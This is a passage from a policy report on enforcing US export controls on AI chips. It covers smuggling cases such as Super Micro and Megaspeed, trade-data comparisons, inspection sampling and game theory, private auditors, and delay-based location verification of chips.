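Sellers nevertheless have a financial reason not to look. Suppose an order would earn the seller $1 million, one buyer in ten is a diverter, and a $20,000 check would always expose a diverter. Checking costs the seller $120,000 on average, which is the $20,000 fee plus a one-in-ten chance of losing the $1 million. Not checking costs nothing unless the authorities later prove that the seller looked away. If they prove this in 5 per cent of the cases in which the buyer was a diverter, the penalty has to exceed $24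 million before checking is cheaper. These figures are invented, but they show why a rule against self-blinding may have little effect when violations are hard to prove.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing the customer checks. Exporters would file a report on each large customer, and BIS software would compare the reports with licences and shipping records to find customers nobody had checked. This would catch missing reports more reliably than superficial ones.

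The people best placed to recognise diversion often lack the information they need. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, although since July 2025 it has required permits for American chips to leave the country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. It does not require data centres to disclose who uses their machines. Nvidia collects some customer information from its cloud partners and limits their Chinese business to 49 per cent of the services they sell. After Gigabyte traced the Shanghai rack, Malaysia's trade minister asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its records on them. Singapore's authorities complained that they received "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts when they investigated Megaspeed and other companies in 2025. Sharing existing customer records would cost much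 less than another round of inspections.

### Whether the buyer can power the chips

A seller can learn a lot by asking where a buyer will plug the servers in. Suppose a server costs $300,000 and draws 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a machine with eight H100 chips. A $2.5 billion order would contain about 8,300 servers and need 83 megawatts, or about 100 megawatts if cooling adds a fifth. That much data-centre capacity is hard to hide, and landlords, electricity companies and satellite images can help confirm whether it exists.

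US officials think Nvidia should have applied this test to OBON, the Bangkok company that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case. They say OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space it needed, and that all of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*.

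Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared", and that start-ups can use servers to raise money, including for data-centre space. This is a fair objection to refusing every buyer whose building is unfinished, since companies do order equipment before they have somewhere to put it. But a red flag only requires the seller to ask questions, and a genuine start-up should be able to produce a lease, an agreement with an electricity company or a construction schedule. Nvidia could also deliver the servers in stages as capacity became available.

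The test does little to stop a cloud company from re-exporting servers from a real data centre, but it makes large diversions more expensive because the smuggler needs a plausible building.

### Conditions on H200 sales

Besides limiting the volume of H200 sales to China and requiring laboratory tests, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires exporters to describe how the recipient will secure its building and screen its customers. Exporters must also confirm that the chips are not for military use, and list every remote user who is in China or one of seven other countries, or whose company has its headquarters there. A recipient that rents out the chips needs BIS authorisation to transfer model weights trained on them to a user it has not disclosed.

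The laboratory test is the most reliable of these checks. An American company with no stake in the sale chooses the sample and measures whether the chips perform as declared. This prevents an exporter from passing off a stronger chip as an H200, but it does not show who will use the chip. For the other conditions on use, BIS relies mainly on statements by the exporter and the Chinese recipient. It promises to check these statements routinely by any method it considers appropriate, but the conditions do not require anyone to inspect the chips after delivery. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, doubt that the United States can audit compliance effectively once the chips are in China. Buyers can move the chips after import, shell companies can hide the real user, and many Chinese companies serve both civilian and military customers.

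Reporters from The New York Times tested the vetting by visiting some of the companies BIS had approved. Their report, *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (The Business Times, 2026), describes the listed address of New Matrix, a 17-month-old company in Beijing, as an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's managers had no record of the company. Chinese corporate records on WireScreen connected two of New Matrix's main owners to Wise Road, a private equity firm the US put on the Entity List in 2024. At the address of another approved company, Maginfra, the reporters found a small locked room with a few desks. Analysts believe Maginfra is an offshoot of Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List, because the two share staff and patents.

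The reporters also found that several executives of Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology, which received a licence to buy H200s, are related to the founder of a cloud company that has sold services to military contractors. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that around two dozen companies have been approved, including Baidu and BYD. According to The Insider's *NYT*, a Russian-language summary of the report, BIS said it reviews all applications carefully, and Nvidia said the sales support American jobs.

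None of this proves that chips would have reached the Chinese military. A new company may work from another address, and a family tie does not show that a sale took place. It is harder to explain why BIS cleared New Matrix and Maginfra to assemble servers for other companies when it is unclear who those customers are. Investigating an assembler does little good unless someone also identifies the company that will receive the finished server. The reporters used the kind of ownership search that Avellar and Grunewald recommend and visited each office. If BIS made the same checks, it either did not find the connections or did not think they mattered. The harm so far is probably small because few of the approved H200s have arrived, but the approvals make the sales look better controlled than they are.

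### Comparing two countries' trade records

Goods that cross a border usually appear in both countries' records, as an export in one and an import in the other. The mirror-statistics method compares the two sets of records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a comparison that Epoch AI published in September 2026. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. Epoch AI calls the $3.2 billion gap consistent with more than $3 billion in smuggled chips.

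Smuggling can produce such a gap because the exporter has more to fear than the importer. A company that ships controlled servers out of Malaysia has reason to hide them, because US law forbids the re-export and Malaysia has required a permit since July 2025. In China, by contrast, a Shanghai company pledged the Gigabyte rack as security for a bank loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million), according to Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026).

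If the whole gap were eight-chip servers at $300,000 each, it would amount to about 10,700 servers and 85,000 chips. But there are several innocent explanations, and some could account for far more of the gap than others.

Import figures usually include freight and insurance, while export figures leave them out. Even if freight and insurance added 10 per cent, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would rise only to $0.66 billion. Goods that leave in December and arrive in January can also distort a comparison, but over two years the effect should be small.

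Differences in how countries record a shipment's journey are more serious. Customs officials normally record imports by the country where the goods were made, and exports by the destination the seller declares. If a factory in Malaysia sells an ordinary server to a dealer in Hong Kong, who sells it on to Shanghai, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia. Malaysia's and China's figures for trade with each other then differ, even though nobody smuggled anything. Goods that only pass through a Malaysian free-trade zone may not count as Malaysian exports.

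Malaysia builds many servers. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market-research firm, reported in July 2025 that Super Micro's new plant in Johor could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled racks there since 2023. At an average of $55,000 per rack, one year of Super Micro's full capacity would be worth more than the entire gap. Factory output alone therefore cannot rule out the innocent explanation, although this calculation does not show that so much of the output went to China through a third country.

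The rule on origin may also keep some diverted servers out of the gap, because China should record a server made in Taiwan as Taiwanese even if smugglers moved it through Malaysia. The $3.2 billion is therefore a strong reason to investigate, but a poor measure of how much smuggling took place.

Investigators could use Hong Kong's records of re-exports to China to see how many Malaysian-made servers took that route. They could also use prices to distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones, because an AI server costs many times as much. Nvidia places its AI servers under customs code 8471.50 and most accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30, but the codes alone cannot separate AI servers from basic laptops, according to TrendForce (2025).

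### What trade data can show in time

Epoch AI published its comparison more than eight months after the end of the period it covered, too late to stop any of the shipments. Monthly statistics can give an earlier warning. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million in March 2024 and $3.4 million in March 2023. Analysts had noticed the surge by mid-May.

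A jump of that size could have prompted inspections of Malaysian data centres while many of the servers were still there. It did not prove diversion, since Malaysia was building data centres quickly and lawful buyers wanted to stock up before a planned US rule restricted their purchases. Daniel Remler, a former head of AI policy at the State Department, told Bloomberg he had never had a straight answer about how Southeast Asia could absorb so many chips without serving customers in China. This is the electricity test applied to a whole region. Epoch AI's new database of AI chip imports, which uses customs records to estimate where computing power ends up, could make this comparison routine, though chips that serve Chinese customers remotely would still look like ordinary Malaysian demand.

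Investigators cannot identify a suspect from national totals, so they buy records of individual shipments from commercial data companies. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Some of the records omitted freight, weight or insurance values, and one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million worth of chips in one day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) traced six shipments worth $642,060 to two Chinese companies.

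The shipments that C4ADS identified are worth less than half a per cent of Epoch AI's gap for Malaysia alone. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the available documents, so it would miss any declared as "electric components", and it says that its totals almost certainly understate the trade. Shipment records can therefore give investigators names and addresses, but mostly those of people who made little effort to hide. The records also arrive late. In May 2025, All Eyes on Wagner described shipments from July and October 2024.

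Customs authorities could act faster, because they receive declarations when the goods move. Taiwan could tell Malaysia about each large shipment of servers, and Malaysian officers could then question any buyer that soon applied to export goods of similar weight under another description. Smugglers could split the shipments or use another country. It would be harder for them to close the gap between Malaysia's export statistics and China's import statistics, because the importer in China would also have to misdescribe the servers. The importer would then lack accurate papers to insure them or borrow against them.

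## Inspecting data centres

Export papers can show that a data centre received 40 servers, but somebody has to look inside to find out whether they are still there. BIS calls an end-use check made after delivery a post-shipment verification. The officer has to travel to the site, get the host's permission to enter, and be able to tell a working server from a dummy with the right label.

### A visit, step by step

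Avellar and Grunewald describe how BIS or an accredited auditor could inspect a data centre. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia has declared 250 servers with eight chips each, or 2,000 chips in total.

Site visits are expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and for cases in which a cheaper check has found something unusual. BIS should probably also choose a few sites at random, so that smugglers who look respectable still risk an inspection.

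BIS must also decide how much notice to give before an inspection. Notice gives honest staff time to find their records, but also gives a smuggler time to stage the site. But BIS cannot just arrive unannounced at a foreign company's building, because it needs the company's consent and often the host government's help. It could make access at a day's notice a condition of the export licence, so that the buyer agrees before the chips leave.

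Before the visit, the company sends the inspectors its licence, end-use statement, list of serial numbers, map of the racks and receiving logs. It also names everyone who will accompany them, and the inspectors check those people's credentials on arrival. The check guards against impersonation. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection.

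Inside the data centre, the inspectors draw a random sample from the list of serial numbers and ask to see those machines. They have to choose the sample themselves, because a host would show them only servers that are still there. They also compare the machines' labels with the company's inventory system. Even without a good list, a visit can reveal that a company's building could not hold the chips it has bought.

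The inspectors should then check that the machines work. They can look for signs that someone has moved a label, and switch a server on. The strongest version of this test uses attestation, in which a chip proves its identity cryptographically with a stored secret key that a replica would lack. Because attestation takes more time, Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers to screen the machines and attestation to confirm the result. Inspectors should also use attestation on machines whose labels look right, because a careful smuggler makes sure that they do. If the servers are still in boxes in a warehouse, the inspectors would have to take some of them to a place with enough power and cooling to run them.

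Finally, the inspectors upload photographs marked with the time and place, and write a report on the chips they verified, any discrepancies and the company's explanations. BIS can use the report to order another visit or to decide whether to renew a licence. The report should give separate totals for labels read and chips tested, because reading a label is much weaker evidence than testing the chip.

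### Replicas in the Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server builder Super Micro. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang told executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for the company's own use, and that a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors call the buyer "Company-1", and the press has identified it as OBON, the Bangkok company whose electricity supply US officials questioned.

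The $2.5 billion in news reports is what Company-1 spent on Super Micro's servers in 2024 and 2025. The $510 million covers only the American-assembled servers that the conspirators allegedly diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre space. For an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly filled rented storage with non-working replicas. Prosecutors say there were thousands of replicas in all, and that the conspirators reused some of them for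 a Commerce Department inspection in December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas by using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers.

Both visits came months after the alleged $510 million diversion, too late to recover those servers, though an inspector who recognised a replica might have stopped later orders. The effort put into the replicas suggests that the conspirators feared the inspections. Still, they paid for replicas rather than give up the trade, which makes sense if the replicas cost little compared with the profit on the real servers.

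Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* (UA.News) reports that the court will sentence him in September 2027, that Liaw has not pleaded guilty, and that Chang has not appeared in court. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November to March 2027. As of December 2026, neither Liaw nor Chang has stood trial. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says an independent review found that its current senior managers did not know about the alleged scheme.

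### How many chips to check

An inspector does not have to examine every chip to find a large diversion. Suppose that d chips are missing from a declared total of N, and that the inspector asks to see n of them, chosen at random. Each missing chip has a chance of n/N of falling into the sample, and so a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping it. If we treat the missing chips as independent, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − n/N)^d. Let b be the chance of overlooking the diversion that BIS is willing to accept. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

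n ≈ N(1 − b^(1/d))

If 200 of a data centre's 2,000 chips are missing, an inspector needs to check about 30 to keep the chance of overlooking the diversion to 5 per cent. This figure comes from an approximation that nuclear inspectors also use.

| Chips declared | Chips missing | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 200 | 30 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 30 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 280 |
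| 2,000 | 1 | 1,900 |

When many chips are missing, the number of checks needed to detect this depends mainly on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. Sampling therefore works well against a company that has sold a tenth of its machines, but badly if the company sells only a few at a time. A smuggler could keep the losses at each site small, but would then need many sites to move a large number of chips.

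The inspector also has to sample by server, because smugglers usually take whole servers. If a tenth of the servers are missing and the inspector saves time by checking 30 chips in only four servers, the chance of finding that any are missing is about 35 per cent. Checking one chip in each of about 30 randomly chosen servers raises that chance to about 95 per cent, but takes longer because the inspector has to visit more servers.

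The calculation so far assumes that a missing chip leaves an obvious gap. Suppose instead that a smuggler has replaced each missing chip with a replica, and that the inspector recognises only one fake in five. Each check then has a 2 per cent chance of detecting a fake (a 10 per cent chance that the chip is fake, multiplied by a 20 per cent chance that the inspector notices). The chance of detecting at least one fake in 30 checks is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45 per cent. The inspector would need about 150 checks to get back to 95 per cent.

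Even that estimate may be too optimistic, because it treats every replica as a separate chance of detection. If one workshop made all the replicas, an inspector fooled by the first will probably accept the rest. In the extreme case, one inspector in five can recognise this kind of replica and the other four cannot, so the chance of detection stays near 20 per cent however many labels the inspector reads.

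Switching the machines on helps much more than reading more labels. If this test exposes every fake, 30 checks are again enough. Inspectors need far fewer checks where most of a site is fake, as prosecutors allege of Company-1's storage. If nine-tenths of the servers are replicas, an inspector who tests two at random has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one.

### Keeping the operator guessing

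Sampling helps inspectors decide what to check, but they must also decide when to visit. Game theorists study this as an "inspection game", in which an inspector with a limited number of visits faces an operator who wants to break the rules undetected. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the American research institute RAND, analysed such a game in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962).

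In a simple example, an inspector can visit a data centre once, in January or February. The operator can divert servers once, in either month, and knows whether the inspector has already visited. The operator gains 1 if it diverts servers undetected, loses 1 if it is caught, and gets 0 if it diverts none.

| Inspector's plan | Operator's best reply | Operator's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always visit in January | Divert in February | 1 |
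| Toss a coin to choose the month | Wait, and divert in February only if the inspector came in January | 1/2 |
| Visit in January with a chance of one in three, otherwise in February | Divert in January, or wait as above | 1/3 |
| Toss a separate coin each month, so that there may be two visits or none | None better than doing nothing | 0 |

The third plan is best if the inspector has exactly one visit. It favours February because a visit in January leaves the operator free for the rest of the game, while an unused visit remains a threat. The fourth plan also uses one visit on average, but the operator can never be sure that a month will pass without one. A fixed quota of one visit per site per year is therefore wasteful even if the date is secret, because once the inspector has left, the operator knows that there will be no more visits that year. BIS could avoid this by sometimes returning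 within weeks.

Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection Games*, discuss what an inspector gains by announcing the probability of a visit and committing to it. Suppose that diversion is not worthwhile if the chance of being caught is above 20 per cent, and that every visit detects any diversion. If BIS announces a 25 per cent chance of a visit, operators who believe the announcement are better off obeying the rules, even though the date is secret. Without such a commitment, BIS has a reason to stop visiting once everyone obeys, since visits cost money and find nothing. Operators can foresee this and start diverting again. The announcement therefore deters diversion only if somebody protects the inspection budget through years in which visits find no violations.

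### Cameras, video tours and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald compare visits with three alternatives that spare the inspector the journey. They judge effectiveness and intrusion as follows.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusion | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site visit | High | High | Officers' time and travel |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Moderate, mostly during installation | Secure cameras, and staff to watch the video |
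| Directed video walkthrough | Medium | Moderate | Auditor's and host's time |
| Random return of chips | High | Moderate | Shipping, secure storage and trained staff |

Fixed cameras can record the racks between visits. Each camera should be in view of another, which would record anyone who covers or moves it. A secret key in the camera can show that the video comes from that device. Someone could still feed the camera a false scene, and AI can now generate convincing video in real time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding laser scanners that detect movement around the racks, so that a smuggler would have to defeat several instruments at once. Operators who promise secrecy to their own customers may still object to permanent cameras.

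In a directed walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the building while an auditor gives instructions over a live link. The auditor might ask the employee to hold up a code, turn into a particular aisle or open a rack. The operator would find it hard to prepare for such requests, and a walkthrough costs much less than flying an auditor to a site in, for example, Malaysia. But the auditor cannot touch anything, so a good replica is more likely to go undetected on video than when an engineer inspects it in person. The auditor could ask for an attestation during the call, but most of the proof would then come from the chip rather than the video.

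Instead of visiting a data centre, BIS can issue a return request. It picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. The short deadline makes it difficult to fetch a chip from China in time, and requiring a well-known courier such as FedEx or DHL makes it harder to hide where the package started. Trained staff there can examine the chip without the host watching, and then send it back.

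Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would add little to the work of a data centre, which already replaces faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a data centre with 2,000 chips would replace nine a year. By the sampling formula, however, BIS would have to recall 30 of the 2,000 at once to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of 200, more than three times the number normally replaced in a year. The burden is small only if BIS requests a few chips from each owner, and then it may take years to catch a diverter. BIS could reduce the disruption by lending replacements from a reserve stock, as Avellar and Grunewald propose.

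Returns also depend on the register of serial numbers and owners, which BIS does not yet have. Visits, video and returns would all be cheaper if delay-based location checks could first narrow down where to look. These checks measure how long a signal takes to reach a running chip and come back.

### The check at Megaspeed

On 24 June 2025, BIS agents visited Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice departments on the visit and its background. Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring showed suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company.

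According to CNA's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore*, the visit was voluntary, and Singapore first learned of the American interest in Megaspeed through it. Singapore's police had been investigating the company since February over possible false declarations about servers that went on to Malaysia. They questioned Huang on the day of the visit and impounded her passport. The two governments had been looking into the same company for four months without Singapore knowing, so sharing information earlier could have helped both.

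The quickest commercial consequence came from Nvidia, which put Megaspeed on its no-sell list that same month, after Commerce had questioned whether Alice Huang had broken export rules, GZERO Media reports. The US government did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit and about two weeks after news broke of an affair between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) quotes Senator Pete Ricketts demanding to know why it had taken so long.

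Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on export controls at the National Security Council, says the listing will barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because Commerce left out a designation that would have extended it to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and that BIS will now review Megaspeed's licence applications with a presumption of denial. The second view seems more convincing for the most advanced chips.

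As of December 2026, the United States has announced no charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. In February 2026, Singapore's police found too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over the declarations. They returned her passport and she left the country. In November, Singapore said it had warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role in the company, and had barred her from returning. Its investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues. Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, report that the US listing also covers a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denies ever diverting restricted chips.

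The visit may have helped to end Nvidia's supply to Megaspeed, but it is unclear whether it deterred anyone else. The 72-chip rack found in Shanghai reached its Malaysian buyer several months after the visit. Financing documents linked the rack to a facility associated with Alice Huang, according to The Rakyat Post. Newsbricks reports that the Malaysian buyer is not among the seven companies on the new list. The rack's route would be consistent with smuggling moving from Megaspeed to another buyer, but nobody has shown that Megaspeed had anything to do with the rack.

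### What BIS can manage

BIS has few people to send. Kit Conklin wrote in the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia in 2025, and that end-use inspections have historically reached less than 1 per cent of goods. Conklin is an executive at Exiger, which sells compliance services, and argues for a law that would probably increase demand for them. But nothing in BIS's budget suggests that it has many more inspectors available.

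BIS's entire budget was $191 million in 2025, as CNAS reported. The White House asked for $313 million for 2026, and the request for 2027 is $450 million. Avellar and Grunewald think even that would leave BIS short, partly because its technology is out of date. More money would not solve every problem quickly, since officers have to learn to recognise fake servers and host countries have to accept the officers.

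Even under generous hypothetical figures, one officer can inspect only a small share of sites. Suppose the officer inspects two sites a week, or about 100 a year, and Southeast Asia has 500 resellers and data centres worth checking. Each site then has a 20 per cent chance of a visit in a given year. If replicas reduce the chance that a visit succeeds to 45 per cent, the chance of detection is 9 per cent. In the earlier example with a moderate penalty, a smuggler would give up only if the expected chance of capture was at least 20 per cent, or 50 per cent if the authorities arrived only after the sale. Random visits by one officer would fall well short of both thresholds. The officer can improve the chance of detection by choosing sites well, as purchase records made possible in the Megaspeed case.

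In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported problems with these visits in *Post-Shipment Verification Provides Limited Assurance That Dual-Use Items Are Being Properly Used*. It found that officials often did not check whether buyers were meeting the conditions of their licences, and often lacked the technical training to do so. Some buyers did not know what the conditions were, and China limited access to the places where the goods had gone. BIS may have improved since then, but visitors who lack technical training are the most likely to accept a convincing replica.

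Host governments also limit inspections. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026, "We do not enforce America's export controls". His government is working on a mechanism that would let the United States enforce them there itself, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. If the two governments agree on access at short notice, that could help more than adding several officers who must arrange each visit in advance.

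The joint statement on Megaspeed reports that prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations into chip smuggling. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has said he fears that these cases are "just the tip of the iceberg", according to a letter from Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga (U.S. Senate, 2026).

### Paying private auditors

If BIS cannot hire enough inspectors, it could let private firms do the inspections, as Aarne and Grunewald propose in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. BIS would accredit independent auditors, who would check paperwork, visit data centres or direct video walkthroughs, and send BIS their findings. BIS could make an audit a condition of a licence, so the number of inspections could grow with exports instead of with the agency's budget. No such accreditation system exists yet.

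Companies already inspect their customers, and prosecutors' allegations show how these inspections could fail. According to prosecutors in Taiwan cited by Focus Taiwan, orders of more than eight servers require the seller's sales staff and technicians to visit the site and confirm the intended use. In one case, prosecutors allege that the defendants hid that the supposed user, Chief Telecom, lacked the electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers, according to a New York Times report cited by GZERO Media.

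An outside auditor does not lose a sale by reporting a discrepancy, but if exporters choose and pay their auditors, a firm that reports every discrepancy may lose clients to a more lenient competitor. The "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro allegations is an extreme example. Most of the damage would probably come from smaller lapses, such as giving ample notice of an inspection or accepting a photograph of a label in place of a test.

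Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central pool and had some measurements repeated. The auditors then reported more truthfully, which led the plants to reduce their pollution. However, a plant that pollutes too much is easier to revisit than a server that has left the country.

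The same arrangement could work for chips. Exporters would pay into a fund, and BIS would assign the auditors and repeat a few of their inspections. Suppose, using invented figures, that a false clean report would earn an auditor $100,000 in later business and that losing accreditation would cost $2 million. If a repeat visit always exposed the lie, BIS would have to repeat just over 5 per cent of the audits to make lying unprofitable. A few government officers could therefore keep many more private auditors honest. BIS would need to repeat the visits soon after the audits, before an operator could claim that missing servers had left in the meantime.

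### Nuclear inspectors and Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has dealt with many of the same problems for decades. Its inspectors compare a state's accounts with what they measure, take random samples, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. The agency first decides how much missing material would matter, which fixes d in the sampling formula. For plutonium, it uses 8 kilograms, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. BIS has no comparable threshold for chips, so nobody can say how many checks are enough.

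The IAEA also has a stronger right to enter sites than BIS, because states accept its inspections by treaty. BIS relies on licence conditions, voluntary visits and the threat of stopping future sales, which works only while a company still wants Nvidia's chips.

These advantages did not prevent the agency's best-known failure. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium in places it had not declared, including buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre the inspectors were visiting. Checking that the declared material was where Iraq said it was could not reveal a separate programme. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the failure partly to the agency's mechanical reliance on inspecting facilities one by one.

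The IAEA then began to assess each state as a whole, using a much wider range of information about its nuclear capabilities. In 1997 it also adopted the Additional Protocol, under which participating states give inspectors more information and broader access. Other UN inspectors in Iraq after the war installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands to confirm that nothing forbidden was happening there. Cameras suited this task because the inspectors already knew which places to watch.

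A chip inspector who visits only the addresses on export licences could miss diversion elsewhere, because a smuggler can keep one site in order while another company in the same group buys servers for China. Assessing a whole country would mean applying the electricity test to all the chips it has imported, then looking for the missing ones in Chinese loan documents and equipment listings. One analyst could probably start this work for Malaysia or Thailand sooner than BIS could train another inspector.

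## Verifying the location of running chips

Delay-based location verification can help to prove where a server is if the server is running and connected to the internet. Signals take time to travel, so a chip that answers a message quickly cannot be far from the computer that sent it. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and less intrusive than any kind of inspection. It could check thousands of chips a day, and inspectors could then visit the sites whose chips gave suspicious answers or none.

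### Timing a reply

The check uses a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location. Suppose a cloud company has declared that a server is in Johor, about 25 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore.

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with the secret key that its manufacturer stored in it, and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and uses the chip's certificate to check the signature.

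The landmark picks a new number each time, so a smuggler cannot record an answer in Johor and replay it after moving the chip. The signature shows that this particular chip produced the answer, so a dummy server fails the check even if its label is perfect. Inspectors can use the same kind of attestation on site, but here it works remotely.

The time on the clock limits how far away the chip can be. If t is the time for the round trip and v is the speed of the signal, the distance d must satisfy

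d ≤ v × t / 2

because the signal has to travel both ways. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The table shows the shortest possible replies to a landmark in Singapore, using approximate straight-line distances.

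| Where the chip really is | Distance from Singapore | Shortest reply through fibre | Shortest reply at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor | 25 km | 0.25 ms | 0.17 ms |
| Hainan, the large island off China's south coast | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Shanghai | 3,800 km | 38 ms | 25 ms |

A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out all three Chinese locations, even if the smuggler had a perfectly straight link that carried signals at the speed of light. This test requires no information about the network between the landmark and the chip. Distinguishing Johor from Singapore would be difficult, because the distance between them adds only a quarter of a millisecond and ordinary network equipment can add more. That is a problem if a licence allows the chip in only one of the two countries, but not if the aim is to keep it out of China.

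A slow reply does not by itself prove that a chip has been diverted, although a fast reply can rule diversion out. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply could be in Shanghai, or it could be in Johor on a busy network. Some internet providers also send local traffic on long detours. If messages between Johor and Singapore went through Hong Kong, each would travel about 5,200 km, and the round trip would take 52 milliseconds even on a perfect connection.

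The implementation plan *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which draws on interviews with seven professors, suggests ways to avoid false alarms. Each landmark would time about 20 messages and keep only the fastest reply, since congestion can delay signals but they can never travel faster than the physical limit. The system would repeat the measurements over hours or days and flag a chip only if the results stayed suspicious. Regulators would also place landmarks in data centres with direct connections to the chip owners' internet providers, which would prevent many of the detours.

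The time a chip spends signing its answer also affects the distance estimate. If the landmark subtracted 5 milliseconds for signing and a smuggler found a way to sign in one, the chip could be 400 km farther away over fibre than it seemed. Counting the whole delay as travel time is safer, but then chips have to sign quickly or they will seem farther away than they are. According to the plan, most AI chips also need the server's ordinary processor to handle the exchange. That processor should only pass on signed messages and must never be able to copy the key.

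### Accuracy, landmarks and cost

One landmark places the chip inside a circle, and overlapping circles from several landmarks narrow down the area. The circles are larger than necessary because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. To shrink them, the plan has landmarks time messages to one another over known distances, then uses the results to estimate how far a signal normally travels in a given time. It sets the limit on that distance so that about 95 per cent of the observed distances fall below it.

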